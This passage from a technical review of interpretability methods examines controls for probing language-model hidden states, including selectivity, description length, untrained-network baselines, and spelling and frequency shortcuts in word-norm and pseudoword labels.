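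| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. Resetting GPT-2's parameters lowered it by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the MLP and 67 for prompting. The trained network's states evidently make words easier to identify, which also helps with random tags. The two controls also rank the methods differently. Prompting has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, but it learned the least from the untrained one, where always guessing the most common tag would have scored 12.6%.

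This complicates comparisons between layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task with ELMo's first layer and 96.6% with its second, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4 because control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on other information about the part of speech. That may be right, but selectivity would also rise if word identity became harder to read and nothing else changed. So in running text, selectivity can increase with depth even when the property becomes no easier to decode.

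Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising memorisation, since people also have to memorise much of what they know about words. They prefer to compare the hidden state with something simpler computed from it, such as the word's fastText vector, and measure how much information the state adds. Belinkov cites later work that found the two approaches nearly equivalent in theory and in experiments. The objection is weaker for norms on held-out words, because memorising the rating of "joy" doesn't help a probe predict the rating of "grief" unless their states have something in common.

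### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needed far more training examples or a much more complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a score that includes this effort. They imagine that Alice knows the hidden states and the labels, while Bob knows only the hidden states. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label, so Alice sends very few bits when the probe is confident and right.

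Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, however. In the online code, they solve this by training identical probes as the labels arrive. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both train a probe on these labels, Alice uses it to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With blocks that end at items t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total length is

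L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states), summing over i = 1 to S − 1

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ items. The code is short if the probe learns the labels from few examples.

Invented numbers for the 648 pseudowords show how this differs from accuracy. Without a probe, the labels cost 648 bits. Suppose that the blocks end at 81, 162, 324 and 648, and that the probes need the following number of bits per label:

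| Layer | First 81 | Next 81 | Next 162 | Last 324 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 178 |
| B | 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 304 |

The probes perform equally well on the last block, but the one for layer B needed more examples to reach that performance. With random labels, the total would be at least 648 bits. Description length could therefore reveal differences in the upper part of Llama's curve for shape, where the accuracies are all too close to 100% to show them.

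Voita and Titov also use a second code, in which Alice sends the probe itself. The length is

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where α is a distribution over probe weights that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and E averages over weights θ drawn from β. The first term is the cost of sending the probe and the second the cost of sending the labels. A complicated probe makes the first term large.

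They repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with an MLP probe. The table shows the probe's accuracy and the length of the online code in thousands of bits. Layer 0 contains ELMo's context-independent word vectors.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
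| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones. A random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag of a word like "love" also depends on the sentence. Description length still distinguished the two tasks, because the random tags took much more effort to learn. Accuracy at layer 0 was higher on the random tags in eight of ten versions of the probe, but their description length was never shorter. Description length also ranked layers 1 and 2 consistently, while their order by accuracy changed with the random starting weights.

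Description length still depends on the kind of probe, the data and, for the online code, the sizes of the blocks. It also measures only how simple the connection between states and labels is. A spelling rule can be very simple, so a short code doesn't show that a probe relies on meaning.

### Selectivity for ratings

For continuous ratings, Tikhomirova and Wulff compute selectivity as

R²sel = R²obs − R²rand

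where R²obs is the probe's result on the real ratings and R²rand its result after they shuffled the ratings among the words. This looks like Hewitt and Liang's formula, but it behaves differently because R²rand is negative.

After shuffling, the hidden states say nothing about the ratings, so the best prediction for a new word is the mean, which gives an R² of 0. A probe that has fitted noise in the training words makes predictions that scatter around the mean, and every deviation adds to the error. On average,

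R²rand ≈ −Var(ŷ) / Var(y)

where ŷ stands for the predictions and y for the ratings. If valence ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7, an R²rand of −0.30 means that the predictions scatter with a standard deviation of about 0.9 points on the nine-point scale, although there is nothing to predict.

The more a probe overfits, the lower R²rand becomes and the more the subtraction adds to selectivity. Here are two invented layers:

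| Layer | R²obs | R²rand | R²sel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.75 |

The probe predicts real ratings better from layer A, but layer B has clearly higher selectivity because its probe overfits more. Overfitting raises selectivity here, whereas in Hewitt and Liang's experiment a probe that could fit random labels had lower selectivity. If the control score were −0.58, the lowest that Tikhomirova and Wulff report, a probe that predicted the real ratings no better than the mean would still have a selectivity of 0.58.

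The probe also fits noise when it trains on real ratings, which lowers R²obs. Subtracting R²rand makes up for this loss but overcorrects, because shuffled ratings are all noise, while real ratings are noise only to the extent that the states can't predict them. If the loss is proportional to the amount of noise, layer B would have an R² of about 0.58 without overfitting, since 0.58 − 0.30 × 0.42 ≈ 0.45, and layer A would have about 0.52. By this rough calculation, layer B is still ahead, but by 0.06 instead of the 0.20 that subtraction gives.

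A stronger penalty on the weights would be a better remedy. If λ is large enough, a ridge probe trained on shuffled ratings predicts nearly the mean for every word, and R²rand is close to 0. Tikhomirova and Wulff chose λ between 1,000 and 10,000, and an R²rand of −0.58 suggests that even 10,000 was too low for some combinations of model, layer and norm. The same λ also has less effect on a layer whose hidden states contain larger numbers, unless they are rescaled first.

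The choice of measure affected their results for encoders such as BERT. The last fifth of the layers contained 30% of the best layers by R²obs but only 7% by selectivity. For decoders, the last fifth contained fewer than 1% by either measure. Studies of ratings should therefore report R²obs and R²rand separately. R²obs already has a meaningful zero, and repeated shuffles can show whether it is higher than chance would produce.

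### Untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks: run the full analysis on a system that can't contain the mechanism in question, and check whether the analysis still finds that mechanism.

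The paper's first example is a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each sentence. Some directions in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations, but a simple probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance, which multiple testing does not explain.

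A random network preserves information about which words its input contains. It gives each token its own arbitrary vector and mixes the vectors in arbitrary ways, so a sentence with "awful" in it still produces different numbers from one with "wonderful". The probe can then learn which differences go with positive reviews, but it learns this from its labelled examples rather than from the network.

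To test whether training made a difference, the paper compares the trained network with B copies that have random weights. It fits a probe to each and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained network, p is 4/101, or 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just below 0.05.

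*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three probing experiments with 100 random networks each:

- **Sentiment:** Linear probes on 1,000 review sentences did much better than guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. At the usual 5% threshold, this means that at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as the trained one. The trained network's advantage did tend to grow in later layers.
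- **Parts of speech:** All layers of BERT seemed informative compared with guessing. Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks.
- **Locations of places:** Probes predicted latitude and longitude from the names of places in Pythia-160m, a small language model. Here the random networks kept the trained initial vectors, which alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end, while the trained layers improved slightly on the random ones and were clearly better in the last part of the network.

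The sentiment result shows that accuracy above 50% isn't evidence of anything BERT learned. The relevant measure is the difference in accuracy between the trained and the random networks. The result doesn't rule out that BERT contains information about sentiment, because the probes had only 1,000 sentences and averaging over all the tokens favours methods that count words.

Resetting all the network's weights to random values tests whether training contributed anything. Resetting only the layers and keeping the trained initial vectors is better for a study of depth, because it tests whether the layers contributed anything. The paper also suggests rotating the hidden states at random. This wouldn't help with the usual linear probes, because a ridge or logistic probe with the penalty described earlier makes exactly the same predictions when its input is rotated.

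Untrained networks can also show how decodability changes across layers without learning. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones, the code for parts of speech took 294,000 bits at both layers. In the trained network, it took 192,000 at the first layer and 216,000 at the second. Random layers therefore don't seem to produce a steady rise in decodability when the probe reads the word's own position. If the probe reads the end of a prompt, though, its accuracy would start at chance even in a random network, and could then rise as attention brings in information about the word. Yuan and colleagues probably read their hidden states there, so they would need an untrained control to show that the early rise in Llama comes from training.

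The paper sorts the ways in which an interpretation can fail into four kinds, and each of them can affect the study by Yuan and colleagues:

- **Estimation error** means that the result would change with other data or another random start. Yuan and colleagues mention only one split, and they give no margins of error.
- **Misspecification** means that even the best explanation of the chosen type fits badly. A linear probe would fail in this way if the states encoded valence only in a nonlinear form.
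- **Non-identifiability** means that incompatible explanations fit equally well. A probe for shape could be reading round and spiky sounds or just the letters that define the labels, and its accuracy would be the same.
- **A mismatch between the measurement and the claim** occurs when researchers measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another. Yuan and colleagues did this when they used an MLP probe and called the properties linearly decodable.

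Repeated runs and error bars deal with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks deal with many of the mismatches. According to the paper, non-identifiability is the most serious of the four because better statistics alone can't resolve it.

### What each control rules out

| Control | False conclusion it can expose | False conclusion it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out words | The states encode a property, when the probe has only memorised individual words | The states encode the property, when the probe relies on another feature that training and test words share |
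| Random labels, with repeated words | High accuracy in running text reflects grammar or meaning, when the probe could have memorised each word | One layer encodes a property better than another, when they differ only in how easily the probe can identify words |
| Random labels, with each word used once | The probe generalises, when copies of test words have slipped into the training set | Almost any other, since every probe scores at chance |
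| Shuffled ratings | A small positive R² is real, when chance could have produced it | A layer is better, when its probe has only overfitted more |
| Description length | Two layers are equally good because accuracy is equal, when one needs many more examples | The probe has found meaning, when it has found a simple spelling rule |
| Untrained network | The model learned a property, when the probe could find it in scrambled input | The model learned the property itself, when it learned something correlated with it, such as word frequency |

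The shape labels are a hard case for all of these controls. A probe that uses only spelling can succeed on new pseudowords, fail on random labels and produce a short code. It may also do better on the trained network than on an untrained one, because learning how tokens are spelled can help a language model predict text.

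## Shortcuts in the labels: spelling, frequency and related word properties

A shortcut is a feature other than the property of interest that predicts the labels in a data set. Suppose every positive word in a list were longer than every negative one. A probe could then classify all the held-out words correctly by reading their length from the hidden states, and its score wouldn't show whether the states also reflect valence. Unlike memorised labels, a shortcut also helps a probe classify new words, as long as it holds for them.

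### One consonant gives away the shape label

Alper and Averbuch-Elor built their 648 pseudowords from two sets of letters:

| | Spiky | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Consonants | p t k s h x | b d g m n l |
| Vowels | e i a | o u a |

Each syllable is a consonant followed by a vowel, which makes 6 × 3 = 18 syllables per class. The third syllable repeats the first, so there are 18 × 18 = 324 words per class. Words that mix the two sets, such as *kiduki*, don't occur.

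Only the letter *a* appears in both classes, so any single consonant determines the label. The rule "spiky if the first letter is p, t, k, s, h or x, otherwise round" labels all 648 words correctly. A rule that uses only the vowels would be right about 94% of the time, because it would have to guess only on the one word in nine that has no vowel except *a*.

A random split into training and test words doesn't remove the shortcut. Each syllable begins 18 words, so a typical test word shares its first syllable with about 14 training words. The probe might not need information about letters, because it could learn which tokens go with which label. We would therefore expect a probe that recognises a dozen consonants or a few dozen tokens to reach the 99% accuracy that Yuan and colleagues found at layer 10.

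Shuffling the labels word by word can't expose this, because it breaks the letter rule as well as any link with shape.

Yuan and colleagues may not have used exactly these words. Five of the ten examples they print break the rules of the construction, besides having only two syllables. *Gobo* contains only letters from the round set, but its label is "spiky". *Giki* and *mumi* mix the two sets, and *bowa* and *zaza* contain consonants from neither. If the probed list also contained such words, the first-letter rule could score below 100%.

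### Tests that a letter-reading probe would fail

Researchers could test whether a probe has learned more than separate letters by training it on words made from four consonants in each class and testing it on words made from the other two. The vowels would still reveal the class, so this requires new words in which both classes use all five vowels. Each class would then have 20 training syllables and 10 test syllables, which make 400 training words and 100 test words. A probe that has learned only separate letters would have no information about the held-out consonants, so it should score about 50% on average over the 225 ways of choosing them. A clearly higher score would mean that the hidden states group the consonants in a way that matches the labels.

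That grouping might still have nothing to do with shape. Alper and Averbuch-Elor chose the consonants mainly by voicing. The vocal cords vibrate for *b*, *d*, *g*, *m*, *n* and *l* but not for the spiky set. A language model could have learned which letters are voiced without connecting them to round things. The consonants *v* and *z* could separate the two explanations because they are voiced, but an earlier study that Alper and Averbuch-Elor cite found that people associate them with sharper shapes. A probe would classify *zaza* as round if it had learned voicing and as spiky if it had learned the human association.

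Researchers could also extend the control with randomly grouped consonants to all 462 ways of dividing 12 consonants into two groups of six. For each division, they could build words in the same way, again with all five vowels in both groups, and train the same probe. If the real division were easier to learn than the 461 others, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 462, or about 0.002.

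Some of these divisions are better controls than others. In 36 of them, only one pair of consonants has swapped sides, so most of the real division remains. In 200, each group contains three round and three spiky consonants, so none of the real division remains. Some of these 200 still follow natural classes of sounds. One puts *p*, *t*, *k*, *b*, *d* and *g*, which all briefly stop the airflow, in the same group. A model that learned this division as easily as the real one would seem to know about speech sounds in general. Since accuracy is close to 100% from layer 10 onward, the comparison should use description length or the number of training words the probe needs.

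Real words offer a simpler test of whether a probe trained on the pseudowords has learned shape or letters. Needles and daggers are pointed, but all the consonants in *needle* and most of those in *dagger* come from the round set. Peas and tires are round, but all the letters in *pea* and most of those in *tire* come from the spiky set. The probe would get such words right if it had learned shape rather than letters.

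### From adjectives to pseudowords

Alper and Averbuch-Elor themselves used a stronger test than a trained probe. They studied two models that connect text with images. CLIP turns both into vectors, so that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together, and Stable Diffusion generates images from text. The test has four steps:

1. Choose ten adjectives for spiky things, such as "spiky", "jagged" and "pointed", and ten for round things, such as "round", "curved" and "plump".
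2. Put each adjective into the sentence fragment "a 3D rendering of a … object", compute its CLIP vector and scale the vector to length 1.
3. Add up the spiky vectors and subtract the round ones. The result w is a direction from round to spiky.
4. Compute the vector v of each pseudoword in a similar fragment, and score the pseudoword by v·w, with both vectors scaled to length 1.

For Stable Diffusion, they generated 50 images per pseudoword and used the average of the images' CLIP vectors as v. They also ran the test in reverse, building the direction from the pseudowords and scoring the adjectives. The table gives the AUC for both versions. The last four models are text-only encoders trained to give similar sentences similar vectors.

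| Model | Adjectives to pseudowords | Pseudowords to adjectives |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| SMPNet | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| SDRoBERTa | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SMiniLM | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| SALBERT | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The adjective direction's AUC of 0.77 is far below a trained probe's, but it is better evidence of sound symbolism. A probe trained on labelled pseudowords can use any difference between the two classes, most obviously their letters. The adjective direction comes from real words whose meanings differ in shape, and uses no pseudowords or their labels. It can separate *kitaki* from *bodubo* only if the model already places one of them closer to spiky things.

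The adjectives for spiky things contain slightly more spiky letters, which could reintroduce the letter shortcut. Scoring each adjective by its number of letters from the spiky set minus its number from the round set, ignoring *a*, gives an AUC of about 0.59. The reverse scores of CLIP and Stable Diffusion are much higher. But with only 20 adjectives, the standard error of an AUC around 0.8 is about 0.1, so the reverse scores of the two better text-only encoders are hard to tell apart, and SDRoBERTa's is also hard to tell apart from letter counting. Alper and Averbuch-Elor also ranked ordinary English words by their similarity to the two classes of pseudowords. For SMPNet, the ranking partly followed the words' initial letters.

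The pseudoword scores are less certain than the number of pseudowords suggests. Alper and Averbuch-Elor report a p-value below 10⁻³² for CLIP, but this treats the 648 words as independent, although they are built from only 36 syllables. If a model's vectors cluster by letter, even a meaningless direction could separate the two classes with an AUC well above or below 0.5. A better comparison would repeatedly split the same 20 adjectives at random into two groups of ten and build a direction from each split.

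Other results make a coincidence unlikely. With nine prompts, CLIP's AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.84. Three other image generators scored between 0.59 and 0.63, and one of them scored between 0.60 and 0.73 with prompts in Finnish, Indonesian, Hungarian and Lithuanian. Stable Diffusion's images for spiky pseudowords had an average of 12.75 corners, as counted by an algorithm, and those for round ones had 11.47. The models are also unlikely to have copied the effect from descriptions of the experiment, since only 12 captions in a data set of about two billion mention both *kiki* and *bouba*.

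Alper and Averbuch-Elor point out that the models may have memorised links between particular letters and shapes, and they don't claim that the models have learned anything about sound. The transfer test is therefore evidence that the models associate spelling with shape, while the trained probe is evidence only of a difference in spelling.

Researchers could run the same test on Llama by recording hidden states for the 20 adjectives and the pseudowords in a neutral sentence, building a direction at each layer and plotting the AUC over depth. The results for text-only encoders make the outcome hard to predict. The two larger encoders did about as well as CLIP on pseudowords and the two smaller ones were at chance, but even the larger ones are far smaller than Llama.

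### What language models know about letters

A probe can use the letter shortcut only if the hidden states contain information about letters. A language model receives tokens, and a token's identity doesn't indicate how it is spelled, but models still learn a good deal about spelling. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (2021) describes a probe that predicts a token's spelling letter by letter from its initial vector. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, report that initial vectors were enough to spell up to a third of the vocabulary of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

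Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, trained MLP probes on the initial vectors of four models with about seven billion parameters. In three of the models, the probes identified the first letter of a token with more than 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell with each later letter. The models could spell much better than the probes. When prompted, Llama3-8B spelled 94% of the tokens without a mistake, so its layers must supply information that the probe couldn't recover from the initial vectors.

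Hiraoka and Inui used MLP probes because a linear one could not extract the letters, but Acharya and colleagues succeeded with linear probes in all 16 models they tested. They put each word into a sentence that contains no question about it, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence", and read the states at the word's own tokens. More than half of the first-letter information that the probes recovered, beyond a baseline, was already present in the initial vectors. Acharya and colleagues' data split may explain part of the disagreement. They kept test words out of the training set, but a test word could share a token with a training word, so, as they acknowledge, the probe might have recognised the token. In Hiraoka and Inui's data, every token occurs only once.

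Letter information also changes with depth. *SubTokenTest* (2026) used linear probes to predict how often each letter occurs in a text from the states of Qwen-2.5-7B. For ordinary words, performance rose sharply in the first two or three layers. For random letters and misspelled words, it rose again in deeper layers. Pseudowords probably behave more like random letters, since the model has no single token for most of them. If a probe for "shape" improves with depth, the improvement could therefore be due to spelling information alone.

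Yuan and colleagues probably read the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The prompt is about shape, so the word's spelling might not be decodable there. The first letter usually is, and a probe can classify the 648 pseudowords from that alone. Acharya and colleagues probed the last token of prompts with a question about a letter and of neutral prompts. With neutral prompts, the probe kept between 64% and 92% of its advantage over the baseline, both for the first letter and for whether a word contains a given letter. They tested real words and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for pseudowords and Llama-3.3-70B.

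Probes for letters can also rely on shortcuts. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) notes that earlier work tested whether a token's vector reveals that the token contains a letter such as *e*, but did not account for length. A ten-letter token is much more likely to contain an *e* than a three-letter one, so a probe could do well by detecting the token's length instead of the letter.

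### Correlated norms

Valence and concreteness can correlate with other properties that a probe can decode, even though they don't follow a spelling rule. Tikhomirova and Wulff give word frequency, age of acquisition, familiarity and lexical decision measures (how quickly and accurately people recognise words) as an example of overlapping norms. Children tend to learn common words early, and adults know these words well and recognise them quickly. These four groups make up 25 of the 58 norms in the study.

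A probe for age of acquisition might therefore detect mostly frequency. Selectivity doesn't correct for this, because shuffling the ratings breaks their connection with frequency as well as with the hidden states. Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully separate overlapping norms. They found similar results when they compared the models again without the frequency counts, but this only removes frequency as a target, and the probes can still use frequency information in the hidden states to predict the other norms.

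A moderate correlation can produce a respectable score. If a norm has a correlation of r with frequency, a linear probe that reads only frequency reaches an R² of r². If both variables follow a normal distribution and researchers divide the words at the median of each, frequency alone predicts the class with an accuracy of

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 60% for r = 0.3, 67% for r = 0.5 and 75% for r = 0.7.

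Researchers often drop words from the middle of the scale to separate the two classes clearly. This is reasonable if they want labels most people would agree with, but it also makes the classes easier to predict from a shortcut. The table shows how often a feature with a correlation of 0.5 would predict the class under the same assumptions.

| Words kept | Accuracy of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| All | 67% |
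| The outer 58% | 74% |
| The highest and lowest tenth | 84% |

The second row corresponds to keeping 600 of the 1,034 words in ANEW, as Yuan and colleagues would have done if they selected their valence words this way. The correlation is invented, and nobody has reported how strongly frequency or length predicts the labels of those 600 words. The calculation still shows that 50% is the wrong reference point for such a list, and that accuracies from studies with different cut-offs aren't comparable.

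### Related words on both sides of the split

Word lists contain many near-synonyms, such as "joyful" and "cheerful", and related forms, such as "happy" and "happiness". If a test word has one closely related word in the list, a random 80/20 split puts that word in the training set about 80% of the time. If it has three, the chance that at least one is in the training set is about 99%. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Tikhomirova and Wulff describe a split that keeps related words in the same set.

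The probe can then predict the rating of "cheerful" because that word's hidden state resembles that of "joyful". This requires the model to represent the two words as similar in meaning, which is less trivial than detecting a letter in a word's spelling. But similar words have similar ratings on almost every norm, so a probe that relies only on resemblance would do well on valence, concreteness and many other properties, even if the model had no common direction for valence that applied to feelings, animals and weather.

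Translation may also cause a simpler problem. If two English words have the same Dutch translation, or two Chinese words look the same in pinyin without tone marks, the same string could appear in both the training and test sets.

Static word vectors, which ignore context, already capture much of this resemblance. Methods such as fastText and GloVe derive them from which words tend to appear near each other in large text collections. Hussain and colleagues trained linear probes on ten sets of such vectors to predict the norms in their database. They also tested vectors derived from human behaviour, such as the words people think of when they see another word. The behavioural vectors predicted norms about as well as the text-based ones and sometimes better, especially for some emotional, social and moral norms. Text-based vectors are therefore a strong baseline, but not the best possible one.

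A study of depth needs this baseline to help distinguish a model that works out a word's valence from nothing from one that moves existing information to where the probe reads it. In English, Llama's valence curve starts at 48% in layer 1. If a probe on static vectors scored 90% on the same words, most of the later rise would reflect the movement of that information. Yuan and colleagues could run this comparison in minutes, and the model's own initial vectors would work nearly as well.

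### Surface baselines

The most direct check for a shortcut is to train a classifier on the shortcut alone. For word norms, this surface baseline might use length, letters and log frequency. If it matches the probe on the same split, the probe's accuracy gives no evidence that the hidden states encode more than these surface properties.

The choice of baseline can completely change a result. Acharya and colleagues measured how much of a probe's performance on a word's last letter remains when the prompt doesn't ask for that letter. With three examples in the prompt, about half remained (0.503) when the baseline was always guessing the most common letter. None remained (−0.009) when they used a stricter baseline, the best of several predictors that use only such things as the word's length and which letters it contains. The apparent knowledge of the last letter was therefore information that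 any of these simple predictors could use.

Acharya and colleagues had more trouble with a task that asks how often a letter occurs in a word. Length alone predicted the answer 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always guessing the most common answer, because they had chosen similar numbers of words for each answer and only fairly long words contain a letter three times. Probes beat the full baseline in only 2 of 16 models. Matching the answers for length left two other shortcuts. The letter was *e* in about half of the items with three occurrences, and words without repeated letters always had the answer "one". After the researchers also controlled for these, length, repetition and the queried letter predicted the answer no better than guessing. The set of letters in a word still predicted the answer 40% of the time, but the probes now beat that baseline in 14 of the 16 models.

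This case suggests that researchers who remove one shortcut should expect to find others. It also shows that removing shortcuts can strengthen a finding, since the probes did better against the baseline on the cleaner data.

### Removing a feature or conditioning on it

A probe may beat a surface baseline and still owe part of its score to the same features. One way to find out how much is to remove the feature from the hidden states. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, did this for a probe that predicts whether a small Qwen model will solve a programming task. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code. Longer prompts might describe harder tasks, so Di Cicco fitted a regression for each entry of the hidden state,

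hⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼx + eⱼ

where x is the length of the prompt, and trained a new probe on the remainders eⱼ. Di Cicco estimated the coefficients from the training tasks only, so that no information about the test tasks could leak in. Averaged over 50 random splits of 444 tasks, the AUC was 0.657 for prompt length alone, 0.881 for the original probe and 0.842 after the removal.

Most of the probe's performance therefore doesn't come from length. The procedure removes only the linear effect of length, but more flexible models of length predicted success no better than the linear one, so the probe probably had little information about length left to use. A larger limitation is that length was the only feature tested. The tasks range from easy to hard, and a classifier given the words of the prompt might have identified many of the hard ones.

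Conditional probing keeps the simple features and asks what the hidden state adds to them. One trains a probe on the baseline features b, trains another on b together with the hidden state h, and calculates

gain = S(b, h) − S(b)

where S is the score on held-out words. With cross-entropy C in place of the score, C(b) − C(b, h) estimates how many bits the state provides about the label that the baseline doesn't. Suppose that frequency and length predict age of acquisition with an R² of 0.40, the hidden state alone reaches 0.55 and all of them together reach 0.60. The state then adds 0.20. Reporting only the 0.55 would suggest a much larger contribution.

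In conditional probing of the 648 pseudowords, the letters already predict every label, so C(b) is 0 and no model's hidden states can add anything. Human ratings would leave something for hidden states to predict, because people don't rate all the words in a class as equally round. But conditioning on letters would still remove most of the sound-symbolism effect, which in people comes mostly from the sounds that the letters record. To demonstrate sound symbolism, researchers need to show a connection with shape, which the transfer from adjectives tests directly. Conditional probing works well for valence or concreteness, because spelling and frequency are incidental to those properties.

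The correction also has its own error. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to detect whether language models had seen a benchmark's questions during training. A probe that separates suspected questions from unseen ones will use any difference between them, such as topic or style, so Braun subtracted a baseline for these surface differences. The baseline itself changed with depth, by up to 29 percentage points in a comparison of texts from different periods. It also varied with the random split, by 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as expected by chance alone. The only apparently significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 once Braun accounted for this variation.

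When probing across layers, researchers need to calculate the baseline correction separately for each layer, because surface features can become easier or harder to decode with depth. They also need to repeat the whole procedure, including the correction, over many splits, because with 120 or 130 test words, a gain of a few points could easily come from the baseline.

### Grouped splits and misleading cues

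A grouped split keeps related items together in either the training set or the test set. For word norms, researchers could group inflected forms and near-synonyms, for example by clustering static vectors, and hold out whole groups. They could also hold out topics, so that a valence probe trained on words for feelings and events is tested on words for animals and food. Holding out consonants does the same for pseudowords. Scores will usually fall under such a split, and the size of the drop indicates how much the probe relied on closely related items.

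Items with misleading cues are a stronger test, because a probe that uses the shortcut should get them wrong. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) combined both methods to study what a request requires from a language model. Their linear probes predicted whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, as a booking does. These three yes-or-no properties give eight classes.

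Requests about flights might tend to be bookings, so a probe could learn topics instead of requirements. Choo and colleagues therefore wrote requests in families of eight, with one request from each class and all eight set in the same scenario, and kept each family in one part of the split. They also kept five whole domains for testing. Separately, they collected 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong answer. One mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests that the model needs to look something up, but the request already contains the number needed.

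The table gives the percentage of requests for which all three predictions were right. The text-only baselines used word counts, short sequences of words and letters, or vectors from a separate sentence encoder.

| Test set | Probes on four models | Text-only baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 92.5–94.8 | 83.3–86.0 |
| Misleading wording | 58.2–62.3 | 35.9–38.6 |

On the main test, the baselines came within about ten points of the probes, even though guessing would give only 12.5%. Without the baselines, an accuracy of 94% would have looked like much stronger evidence than it is. On the misleading requests, the probes led by about 20 points or more, so they must have used something that the baselines missed. But their accuracy also fell by more than 30 points, which suggests that they relied partly on the same cues.

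The probe's advantage over the best baseline also differed between properties. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe was right on 97% of the misleading requests about whether something would change, compared with 79% for the best baseline. On whether a request needs outside information, the probe scored 73% and the best baseline 65%, a difference of only 6 requests out of 77.

Researchers could build similar items for valence. "Harmless", "painless" and "flawless" are positive words that contain negative ones, and "heartless", "joyless" and "worthless" are the reverse. A probe that detects only the valence of a familiar token would tend to get these wrong, at least when the tokenizer splits them into their parts, while one that decodes the valence of the whole word should get them right.

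## Where in the network word properties are easiest to decode

A depth profile plots a probe's score against layer depth, with the same kind of probe trained on every layer. Yuan and colleagues conclude from such profiles that valence and sound symbolism become more decodable in deeper layers. Other researchers have measured profiles for dozens of word norms and for the emotional content of whole texts, and most found the highest scores well before the last layer.

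### Best layer and centre of mass

The simplest summary of a depth profile is the best layer, the one with the highest score. To compare networks of different depths, researchers divide its number by the number of layers L, so that layer 20 of 40 has a relative depth of 0.5. The centre of mass uses the whole profile instead. It is the average relative depth, with each layer weighted by how far its score exceeds the lowest score in the profile:

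COM = Σ (ℓ/L) · (S(ℓ) − S_min) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S_min), summing over the layers ℓ = 1 to L

Here S(ℓ) is the score at layer ℓ. Tikhomirova and Wulff use selectivity as the score. For ratings, selectivity is the probe's R² minus its R² on shuffled ratings.

The two summaries can put norms in opposite orders. Here are invented scores for two norms in a network with five layers:

| Norm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Depth of best layer | Centre of mass |
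|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Norm A has the earlier best layer but the later centre of mass. Its best layer leads by only 0.02, so a different sample of words could easily make layer 5 the best, while the centre of mass would hardly change.

The centre of mass has its own weakness because it depends on the lowest score. A profile that rises evenly from 0.50 to 0.58 over five layers has a centre of mass of 0.80. If only the first score drops to 0.10, the profile rises much more steeply overall, yet its centre of mass moves earlier, to 0.71. A nearly flat profile also has a centre of mass, even if its variation is only noise.

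### Fifty-eight norms in ten models

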